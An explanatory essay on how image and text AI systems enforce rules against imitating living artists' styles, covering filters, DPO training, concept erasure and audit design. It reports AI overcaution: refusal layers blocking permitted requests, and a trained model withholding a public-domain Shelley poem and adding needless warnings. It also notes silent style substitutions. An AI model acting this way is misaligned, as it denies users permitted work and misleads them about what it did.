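On the outside testers' prompts, unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrong refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. For every 1,000 requests of each kind, chat refusals would prevent 16 unsafe results and block 85 more requests that OpenAI's policies allowed. This may be an acceptable trade-off for preventing sexual images of children, but it is a poor one for preventing imitation, because one more picture in an artist's style usually does little harm.

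The loss was much smaller on the real-world prompts, where both effects came to about three per 1,000. Unlike most users, people trying to break a system write prompts close to the limits of its rules. But a rule that allows imitating Studio Ghibli and forbids imitating Miyazaki puts many ordinary requests close to the limit, so the loss under that rule could be nearer to the testers' result.

These scores cover all of OpenAI's image policies together. OpenAI gave separate results for some kinds of content but not for artists' styles. The drop in the score for avoiding over-refusal varies by subject. For erotic content in the testers' prompts, the score fell only from 0.912 to 0.884.

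### Training on good and bad answers

A company can train the model to respond better instead of adding another filter. Trainers show it the same request with two answers, one better than the other. The Model Spec contains such pairs for human readers. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer starts on the plan, and the bad one insists on discussing the ethics first. Pairs can therefore teach a model what to avoid, and also teach it not to refuse or lecture.

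*Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, is a common way to train on such pairs. For a prompt x with a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l, its usual form reduces

−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref is the same probability before this training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts to changes from the starting model. The value falls as the model becomes more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one.

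In *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won't*, Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach models about fair use. They first trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 252 US court cases. They then collected 9,000 prompts in nine risky categories, including fan fiction, translation, verbatim excerpts and imitation of style. GPT-4o wrote the first examples, a smaller model produced many more, and experts checked them. The model trained on court cases and the ordinary Qwen each answered every prompt, and copyright lawyers chose the better answer. Finally, the researchers used DPO to train the model on these choices.

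The researchers scored the results on a scale that combines helpfulness and legal safety, so a model does badly if it fails at either. The score of a version based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04 to 0.76, while SHIELD, an existing method that relies on refusals, scored 0.21. SHIELD reproduced less protected text, as expected from a system that refuses so often. Copyright experts gave the trained model's answers an average of 8.1 out of 10, and 8.2 for requests to imitate a style.

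This is promising, but the researchers designed the main score themselves, and their tables include at least one obvious misprint. The paper's sample answers are also less impressive than the averages. When a student asked for the first stanza of Shelley's "Ode to the West Wind", the model withheld it on the grounds that the poem "enjoys strong copyright protection", although Shelley died in 1822. Another user wanted a song with new characters and a mysterious story like that of "Billie Jean". The model declined to follow the original's "storyline or style too closely" and gave songwriting advice instead, including a warning against similar chord progressions. Yet it wrote a complete new lyric for someone who wanted the emotions of an Olivia Rodrigo song in a historical romance.

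The training data probably encouraged this caution, because all nine categories consisted of legally risky requests and few examples called for simply helping. Sharma and colleagues partly address this by using the trained model only after one program has flagged a request and another has searched the web for the work's copyright status. That search should have shown that Shelley's work is out of copyright.

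For a rule on living creators, the training pairs should include requests that differ in one important detail. If a student wants a paragraph in a novelist's style to study, the better answer should be the paragraph and the worse answer a refusal. If a seller wants the same paragraph to publish under the novelist's name, the better answer should be a short refusal and the worse answer the paragraph. Without such contrasts, the model could learn to refuse whenever it sees a novelist's name. OpenAI warns more generally, in its account of the Model Spec, that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

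### Producing something acceptable instead

With *safe completion*, OpenAI trains a model to turn a forbidden request into one its policies allow, instead of refusing it or fulfilling it as written. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 compares the product's thinking mode, which has this training, with its instant mode. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures, gave them to both modes, and used an AI judge to decide which pictures broke the rules.

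| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke policy before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the prompt filter caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of those that the picture check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of those that either one caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe results after filtering, out of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures, but after filtering the two modes were almost equally safe. The filters missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures from thinking mode, perhaps because its training had dealt with the obvious cases and left the subtle ones. Safe completion therefore mainly benefits the user, who is more likely to get a picture instead of an error message. But OpenAI didn't measure whether users found the replacements useful.

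These figures also cover all policies, and the prompts were much harder than those in normal traffic. The safety system hasn't changed much since then. OpenAI built the one for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, on the same foundations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6.

Safe completion suits requests for a living artist's style particularly well, because most of the request is usually harmless. A user who asks for a dragon in Rutkowski's style can still get a dragon, with a different palette and brushwork. Training should also reward the model for telling the user about the change, or the model will repeat the silent substitutions of 2023.

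### Removing a style from the generator

*Concept erasure* changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen style or subject. ESD, an early method, starts by comparing the noise that the model predicts with and without the artist's name. The difference between the two predictions is what the name contributes to the picture. ESD then trains the model to respond to the name with

ε(z_t, t) − η [ ε(z_t, t, c) − ε(z_t, t) ]

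where ε(z_t, t) is the original model's prediction without the name, ε(z_t, t, c) is its prediction with the name, and η sets the strength of the change. The name now pushes the picture away from the artist's style. Other methods connect the name to a neutral description instead. Erasure can be incomplete, so a company shouldn't rely on it alone.

Removing one style can also damage others. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, erased 50 artists' styles and 50 kinds of object from an image model, one at a time. After each erasure they checked 24 other concepts, of which eight were closely related to the target, eight less closely related and eight distant. When they erased an object, 39% of the total damage fell on closely related concepts and 29% on distant ones. When they erased an artist's style, the damage was spread nearly evenly, with 34% on closely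 related concepts and 32% on distant ones. These percentages don't measure how severe the damage was. Developers often protect a model by listing concepts closely related to the target as things to preserve, but such a list would miss much of the damage from erasing a style.

The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible for the erasure by copying one changed layer at a time from an edited model into the original. The most important of the 16 layers accounted for 72% of the effect for a celebrity's face, 26% for an object, and 21% for an artist's style. Styles are therefore much more spread out across layers than faces, but only slightly more than objects, so the paper's contrast between styles and objects is a little too sharp.

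### How CAPE works

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called CAPE, which suppresses a style while the model generates a picture, without changing the trained model. It begins with three prompts, of which the first two share a style and the first and third share a subject. To suppress Van Gogh's style, for example, the prompts might be a village in Van Gogh's style, a bowl of fruit in Van Gogh's style, and the same village in Monet's style.

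CAPE runs all three prompts and records the model's internal features, the numbers that represent each patch of the picture. It then looks for directions u in these features that make the following ratio large:

uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

A, P and N stand for the first, second and third prompts, and each Σ measures how the features of two pictures vary together. The top of the ratio is large for features that the two Van Goghs share, and the bottom is large for features that the two villages share, so the method avoids directions that mostly represent the village. The weight λ, which the researchers set at 0.2, controls how strongly it avoids them. CAPE keeps the best 15 directions as its estimate of the style.

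While the model generates the picture, CAPE measures how strongly each patch follows those directions. A swirling sky may follow them closely, while a plain wall may hardly follow them at all. CAPE then subtracts the style from the keys and values, two of the three sets of numbers that the model's self-attention layers use to relate patches to each other. Keys and values mostly affect appearance. CAPE doesn't change the third set, the queries, because it has more influence on the layout. The strength of the subtraction varies from 0.6 to 1.8. A strength of 1 would remove the estimated style completely, so the strongest setting pushes the patch towards the opposite of that style.

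Zhang and colleagues compared CAPE with seven other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using seven artists' styles, three prompts for each and five random starting points. The table shows CAPE and its two strongest competitors. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Change in texture and colour | Distance from other pictures in the artist's style | Change in style descriptor | Loss of likeness to the artist's name | Objects still recognisable |
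|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 97.5% |
| MACE | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 4.9 | 97.3% |
| ESD-x | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 4.3 | 93.4% |

CAPE changed texture and brushwork the most and kept the contents of the picture recognisable. But MACE and ESD-x did better on the two measures that come closest to measuring whether the picture still looks like the artist's work. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method can also score well on these measures by changing the whole picture. This objection is reasonable, particularly for ESD-x, which lost more of the objects, but it is weaker for MACE, which kept almost as many as CAPE.

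It is also unclear how well CAPE separates style from content. In another test, it reduced likeness to the artist by 2.7 points. When the researchers swapped the second and third prompts, so that the method should have targeted the subject instead of the style, the reduction was still 2.6 points. Random directions reduced likeness by 1.7 points. The researchers attribute the small effect of the swap to style and content sharing much of their structure inside the model. If so, there may be no method that can remove a style without also affecting content.

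CAPE should damage other artists' styles less than ordinary erasure does, because it acts only when someone requests the target style. The main comparison measured the target style and the contents of the picture, but not the effect on requests for other artists.

CAPE is fast enough to use widely. Preparing it for one artist took 81 seconds, compared with about 15 minutes for ESD-x, and it didn't slow down generation. If one preparation per artist were enough, a single graphics processor could cover 10,000 artists in under ten days. CAPE also suppressed Van Gogh's look when a prompt described his brushwork or disguised his name, both of which defeated a simple filter. But a service would still have to specify which artist CAPE should suppress, so it would need to recognise the described style first.

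Zhang and colleagues expect CAPE to work less well on styles that depend on composition or distorted shapes than on styles that depend on brushwork and colour. CAPE might therefore give little protection to a cartoonist who draws plain lines and oddly proportioned figures. The researchers also adapted CAPE to FLUX, a newer kind of generator, but reported only example pictures. The style remains in the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight version can run it without CAPE.

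## How can anyone check whether a model follows the rule?

Even when a company trains its model on a careful rule, outsiders won't know whether the rule works until someone measures the results. Companies have published very little about this. In March 2025, OpenAI described its refusal for living artists in one short paragraph of the 4o addendum and gave no score for it. The same document reports scores for erotic content, based on 364 prompts from human testers and 927 artificial ones, so OpenAI knew how to test a single policy but either didn't test the living-artist refusal or didn't publish the result.

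The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and 2.5 (September 2026) don't mention artists' styles. For version 2.5, OpenAI sorted its test prompts into nine groups, including hate, self-harm and political content. A final group covers other content, such as religious figures and faked pictures of real people. None of the groups is for imitating artists. Every test prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so the results don't measure how often the model refuses acceptable requests.

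This makes an outside check harder. If Images 2.5 paints a convincing dragon in Rutkowski's style, the filter may have failed, or OpenAI may have dropped the rule. Outsiders can't count failures until OpenAI states its current rule, which it could do in one sentence in the next card.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* lists style among the capabilities that human raters judged, along with text, characters and infographics. This seems to measure how well the model can produce a style rather than whether it follows the rule, so a good imitation of a living illustrator would presumably improve the score.

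OpenAI has published more about its tests for text. It released a first set of test prompts with *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a fuller set of 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, or fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median grade is at least 6. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and their prompts don't cover images, which OpenAI tests internally. Two or three everyday prompts about song lyrics would also show little about how a model handles pastiche.

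Outsiders can run this kind of test too. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%.

Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that companies report a test result for every behaviour in their published rules, or explain why a result is missing. Such reporting would have exposed the missing score in 2025. But Chan warns that pressure to publish results could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. A company can avoid a bad score on imitating artists' styles by having no written rule about it.

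### Refusal and resemblance

An audit needs to test separately whether the system refuses or complies as the rule requires and whether its output resembles the creator's work. A system may refuse prompts that name an artist but still produce a close imitation from a description. It may also accept a forbidden prompt but produce nothing like the artist's style, because it barely responds to artists' names.

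Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran both tests on 14 image models in March 2026 for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026). They measured how often each model refused and how often it produced something recognisable, using 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos. They didn't test artists' styles. Stability AI's models refused about 1% of prompts, and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half. Most models produced recognisable results for 30% to 45% of prompts.

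The results for the actor Daniel Craig show why both the number of refusals and the number of recognisable likenesses matter. In one set of 56 attempts across all the models, the systems refused only 7, which would look lax on its own, but only 19 attempts produced a recognisable Craig. The other 30 produced someone else. The systems refused 15 requests for Wonder Woman, but she still appeared in 40 pictures.

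Naming the subject also made a large difference. The two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of prompts that named their subject. When prompts described the subject without naming it, the 14 models refused 7% to 8% on average and produced a recognisable result for 27% to 28%. An audit that tested only prompts with names would miss most of these recognisable results.

The program that judged the pictures was fairly weak. It was right about 68% of the time on a separate set of labelled images, where always answering "no" would have been right 54% of the time. It also tended to report protected material too often, so the true rates of recognisable output may be lower. A style is probably harder to recognise than a character such as Wonder Woman.

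Refusals can also distort the second test. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, while GPT Image 2 did so for 0.3%. The refusals were concentrated in certain subjects, so the two models' average scores covered different sets of prompts. If a system refuses to imitate the best-known artists but imitates the rest, its average resemblance score will be misleadingly low. Auditors should report the refusals first, then compare images only for prompts that every system answered.

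For a request that the rule forbids, the two tests together give four possible results.

| What the system does | Does the picture resemble the creator's work? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No picture | Follows the rule |
| Produces a picture | Yes | Failure |
| Produces a picture and tells the user it changed the style | No | Follows a rule that allows substitutes |
| Produces a picture without comment | No | Protects the creator, but may mislead the user |

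### How a style descriptor works

A style descriptor lets a program compare the styles of two pictures even when they show different things. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, built one that later researchers have used widely. They started with an existing network that turned images into lists of numbers, which mostly reflected what a picture showed. Two photographs of dogs would get similar lists, while paintings of a dog and a church by the same artist might not.

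To change this, the researchers collected 511,921 images whose captions mentioned at least one of 3,840 artists, media or movements. They then trained the network to give similar numbers to images that shared a tag. In the usual form of this method, training reduces the following error for two pictures i and j with a tag in common:

−log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity between the two lists of numbers, the sum covers the other pictures in the same training batch, and τ controls how much the most similar of those pictures affect the error. The error falls when i becomes more similar to j than to the rest. The researchers also trained the network to match flipped, rotated and resized copies of the same picture. They didn't blur the copies or change their colours, because that would have changed the style.

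To score a generated picture, researchers averaged the numbers representing an artist's real works and measured how close the picture was to that average. After reviewing results for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

Auditors should check these thresholds before applying them. In the StyleProtect experiment, even imitations by models fine-tuned on unprotected artworks had an average similarity of 0.28, which would count as no imitation under these thresholds. The two studies may have made their comparisons differently, so an auditor needs to set a threshold for each test.

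A low score also doesn't show why a style is missing. Greg Rutkowski's style scored low in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Somepalli and colleagues linked this to reports that Stability AI had removed his work from the training data. The company's own explanation, that it had changed the text encoder, would account for the low score just as well.

The descriptor is good at finding related pictures but often matches them to the wrong artist. In a collection by 1,119 artists, it matched a painting to another by the same artist 65% of the time, compared with about 0.09% for random guessing. It confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted Impressionist landscapes, and Picasso with Georges Braque. It may also confuse living fantasy illustrators who work for the same games, so a filter based on it could block one illustrator's style because another had objected.

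Imitation is easier to detect across several pictures than in one. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* describes a classifier that identified the artist of a single real painting 73% of the time. When it took a vote across its predictions for a whole set of one artist's paintings, it identified 89% of 372 artists. An auditor can use the same approach by generating 20 pictures for each artist's name and judging them together.

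That classifier recognised the intended artist in sets of generated pictures for only 20% of the artists. The paper takes this as a sign that the generators, which are now old, could copy few styles. But the classifier had been trained on real paintings. A later classifier by Su and colleagues identified artists in generated pictures 17% of the time after training on real art and 44% after training on generated pictures. The 20% figure may therefore reflect the first classifier's limits as well as the generators'. The first classifier still recognised a few living artists, such as Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka, in at least three-quarters of the pictures made with their names.

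### Can a program tell which artist a prompt named?

Su and colleagues built the largest test of whether a program can identify the artist named in a prompt from the generated image alone. It uses 1.95 million images and 110 artists, and covers four difficulties: artists the program hasn't seen before, long prompts, different generators, and prompts that name two or three artists.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for pictures from SDXL, an open image generator. The 100 familiar artists were in the training data, while the 10 new ones were not. Guessing would be right 1% of the time for familiar artists and 10% for new ones.

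| Method | Familiar artists, simple prompts | Familiar artists, complex prompts | New artists, simple prompts | New artists, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on generated pictures | 76.4 | 40.7 | Can't name new artists | Can't name new artists |
| Prototypical network | 74.9 | 40.3 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| Somepalli and colleagues' style descriptor | 66.4 | 30.1 | 84.6 | 44.4 |
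| CLIP, a general image network | 53.4 | 22.8 | 78.5 | 35.3 |
| Data attribution, CLIP version | 48.1 | 20.3 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| DINOv2, another general image network | 28.7 | 14.1 | 37.2 | 16.4 |

A *prototypical network* learns to place generated pictures near the average of the named artist's real works. Someone can add a new artist by supplying some of that artist's pictures, without retraining the network, which would help check whether little-known illustrators are protected. But the SDXL test had only 10 new artists to choose from. On Midjourney pictures with 96 new artists, the network identified the right artist 17% of the time and the style descriptor 43%, so the descriptor seems safer for new artists.

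Accuracy also depended on the generator. For PixArt, another open model, no method got more than 13% right for familiar artists with complex prompts. Adding training pictures from one generator didn't help with others, so an auditor would have to recheck the program whenever a company released a new model. Prompts with several artists were the hardest. The researchers didn't test fine-tuned models or current generators from OpenAI and Google.

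The programs did better on simpler questions. The best methods correctly judged whether a prompt had named an artist 92.5% of the time for simple prompts and 70.7% for complex ones. Guessing would be right half the time. They also correctly judged whether the artist's work was still outside the public domain 91% of the time for simple prompts and 74% for complex ones. This is close to asking whether the artist is alive, but the researchers treated artists as outside the public domain until 95 years after their death, so the group included people who died decades ago.

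An auditor who wrote the prompt already knows which name it contained, so this kind of program is more useful to someone who sees only the picture, such as Adobe Stock when it enforces its ban on artists' names in sellers' prompts. The benchmark also doesn't directly measure resemblance. If a generator ignores an artist's name, the program gets the answer wrong even though there was no imitation to find.

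The study's pairs of pictures may be its most useful part for an audit. Su and colleagues generated each picture again from the same random starting point, with only the artist's name removed from the prompt. If the version with the name is much closer to the artist's real work, the name made the difference. If both are equally close, the rest of the prompt probably produced the resemblance, and a name filter would not have prevented it.

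### Who should judge the resemblance?

Programs, artists and the public can rate the same picture differently. The artists in Dinu and colleagues' experiment gave ChatGPT's imitations low marks, although computed measures showed a good match in colour and texture. The New York illustrators counted their choice of subject as part of their style, which a descriptor is designed to ignore. Somepalli and colleagues asked 30 untrained people which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth, and most of the programs they tested did better.

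Artists are the best judges of what matters to them in their work, but they may overlook a resemblance that would satisfy a client. A good panel might include art directors and illustrators from the same field who don't know which prompts named the artist. They could match each generated picture to one of four portfolios, including one by an artist with a similar style. The panel would judge a few hundred pictures. The auditors would then choose the descriptor threshold that best matched the panel's answers and use the descriptor to judge the rest.

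Auditors should also expect the panel to disagree. When three people checked whether a descriptive tag such as "broad brushwork" matched a painting, all three agreed only 51% of the time. An audit could report a range, counting borderline pictures as imitations at the high end but not at the low end.

For prose, the auditors could ask readers which of two passages is closer to the novelist's writing, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. For songs, they would need separate questions about voice and style, because the two carry very different legal risks.

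### Designing an outside audit

Auditors should write down the correct response to each prompt before sending any. They would use the same ordinary request each time, such as a lighthouse in a storm, and change only the creator's name. The table uses OpenAI's 2025 rule as an example.

| Name in the prompt | Correct response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A famous living artist | Refuse | Whether the rule works at all |
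| A little-known living artist | Refuse | Whether protection depends on fame |
| A dead artist | Comply | Whether the system refuses too much |
| An invented artist | Comply | Whether anything that looks like a name triggers a refusal |
| A studio | Comply | Whether the system follows the studio exception |
| No name | Comply | What the picture looks like without an artist's influence |

The comparison between invented and little-known artists may be the most informative. A model that learned nothing about an illustrator in training can't distinguish her name from an invented one. If it refuses both requests, it does so without being able to tell whether either artist exists. If it accepts both, the rule doesn't protect her, though the model may not have learned her style well enough to imitate it. The auditors should also upload one of her pictures and ask for another like it. Before testing,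 they must search for each invented name to make sure no artist has it.

Hoag and colleagues found that the models refused requests for more popular subjects only 1.2 times as often as requests for less popular ones, but produced recognisable versions of them 1.7 times as often. An audit that measured only refusals would have missed most of that difference. Auditors testing the imitation of artists should compare both rates for famous and little-known names.

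The prompts should also vary in language, since a filter may miss names in other scripts, and some should use a description instead of a name. They should vary in purpose too. The auditors could ask for a plain picture, a parody, a study exercise and a cover for sale. OpenAI's published rule has no exception for parody or study, so refusing those requests follows the rule, but the same refusals would be mistakes under a rule based on purpose. The auditors could score the responses against both rules if they keep them in full.

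A practical plan would be for auditors to send one request for each of 300 living artists, and similar numbers for the other groups. They could then choose 40 names for closer study and send ten requests per name for each combination of five languages and four purposes, adding 8,000 requests. They should record the date, the model version and any message from the system. Hoag and colleagues used the services' error codes to separate refusals from technical faults such as exceeding a usage limit. Auditors should test both the app and the service for developers, since the two may have different filters.

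Three rates would summarise the results:

- The *failure rate* is the share of forbidden requests for which the system produces a recognisable imitation.
- The *over-refusal rate* is the share of permitted requests that the system refuses.
- The *inconsistency rate* is the chance that two identical requests get different decisions.

If a system refuses a prompt k times in n attempts, its inconsistency for that prompt is

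2k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)]

If a system refuses the same prompt five times out of ten, 56% of the possible pairs of its responses disagree, and if it refuses once in ten, 20% do. The auditors would average this rate over all the prompts. They would have detected ChatGPT's erratic treatment of Ghibli requests in 2025 this way, even without knowing OpenAI's policy.

A company should publish the failure and over-refusal rates together, because a system can eliminate failures by refusing everything, or over-refusals by refusing nothing. OpenAI's scores for 4o image generation showed how much an extra layer of refusals could reduce failures while increasing over-refusals.

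### How many tests are enough?

Even if the system refuses all 300 requests for living artists, its true failure rate could be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the auditors can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

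Suppose the auditors test 30 artists, ten times each. If the filter uses a list of names, all ten attempts for an artist will probably have the same result, so the test is closer to 30 independent trials than 300. With no failures in 30 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%. The result also applies only to the kind of artist tested, so testing 300 famous artists would provide almost no evidence about illustrators with small followings.

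After an update, auditors can send the same prompts to both versions of a model and count only those with different results. OpenAI did this for Images 2.5. The share of all test prompts that got a forbidden picture past the safeguards fell from 1.64% to 1.09%, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. An audit of artists' names could easily have the same problem if failures were rare.

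### Why an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time

Suppose that in ordinary use people send a million requests, and 1% of them name a living artist. A filter catches 95% of those, which is its *recall*, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but both rates would be good for a filter.

| | Names a living artist | Doesn't name one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
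| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |

The filter flags 29,300 requests, and only 32% of them name a living artist. If the company refused every flagged request, it would wrongly refuse about two requests for every one it refused correctly. Someone wrongly refused might want a typeface named after its designer or a birthday message for a person who shares a painter's name.

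The same filter would look excellent in many tests. If half the test prompts named living artists, 98% of its flags would be correct. A company could publish that figure honestly and still annoy thousands of users a day. Readers of a test report therefore need to know how common living artists' names were in the test and are in real requests.

The real share of requests that name a living artist is uncertain. About a quarter of the Midjourney prompts that Su and colleagues sampled named at least one artist, living or dead. If 10% of requests named a living artist, 84% of the filter's flags would be correct. At the original 1%, cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that figure to 83%. A company could reduce false alarms by having the chat model read each flagged request in context before refusing it.

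Checking finished pictures would be much less accurate with current tools. Suppose a check was right 92.5% of the time, both for requests that ask for imitation and for those that don't, matching the best detector of artists' names on simple prompts. If 1% of requests asked for imitation, only 11% of the check's flags would be correct. The check could help select pictures for a closer look, but its flags would be a poor reason to refuse requests automatically.

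### Who could run the audit?

The company has the best information and the strongest reason to present it favourably. It knows how often users name living artists, what each filter caught and whether a rewritten prompt replaced the name. Outsiders can measure failures, over-refusals and inconsistency by using the product, but they can't estimate how often the filter's flags are correct in ordinary use without traffic figures from the company. Totals would be enough, so the company wouldn't have to reveal anyone's prompts.

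Outside auditors have interests too. Hoag and most of the other researchers on that study work for Sony AI, and Sony owns characters and music that AI models can copy. An artists' union would also have a reason to look for failures. Neither interest makes the results wrong, but a university group with several funders might convince more people. It could publish its method in advance and keep some of the names secret until after the test, so that a company couldn't add them to a blocklist beforehand.

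Auditors would need a fixed version of the model, a high enough usage limit and clear codes for refusals. They would also need legal protection, because a proper test involves requesting exactly what the rule forbids, and companies such as Midjourney can ban users who break their terms. Before the test, a company should promise in writing not to ban or sue auditors who follow an agreed plan, even if they publish bad results.

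Auditors need living artists' pictures for comparison, and the artists could object. The simplest solution is to ask them for permission and pay them for their time on the panel. Some will refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't, so the auditors should report how many refused. They should also delete the imitations afterwards, or keep them where nobody can mistake them for the artists' own work.

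Publishing every result could hurt the people the audit is meant to help, because a list of illustrators whose names got past the filter would show imitators whose work the model will imitate. The auditors could publish the overall rates and give the names only to the company and the artists concerned. Hoag and colleagues took a similar precaution by printing sample pictures without identifying the model that made each one.

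No regulator seems likely to require such an audit soon. Chan explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to submit their rules for model behaviour to the EU's AI Office. But companies probably only have to document how well their models follow those rules when the behaviour is linked to *systemic risks*, such as harmful manipulation. Imitating an illustrator is unlikely to count. Chan leaves open how third parties could help check compliance. For now, outside researchers would have to start with the public products and rely on companies to provide the rest voluntarily.
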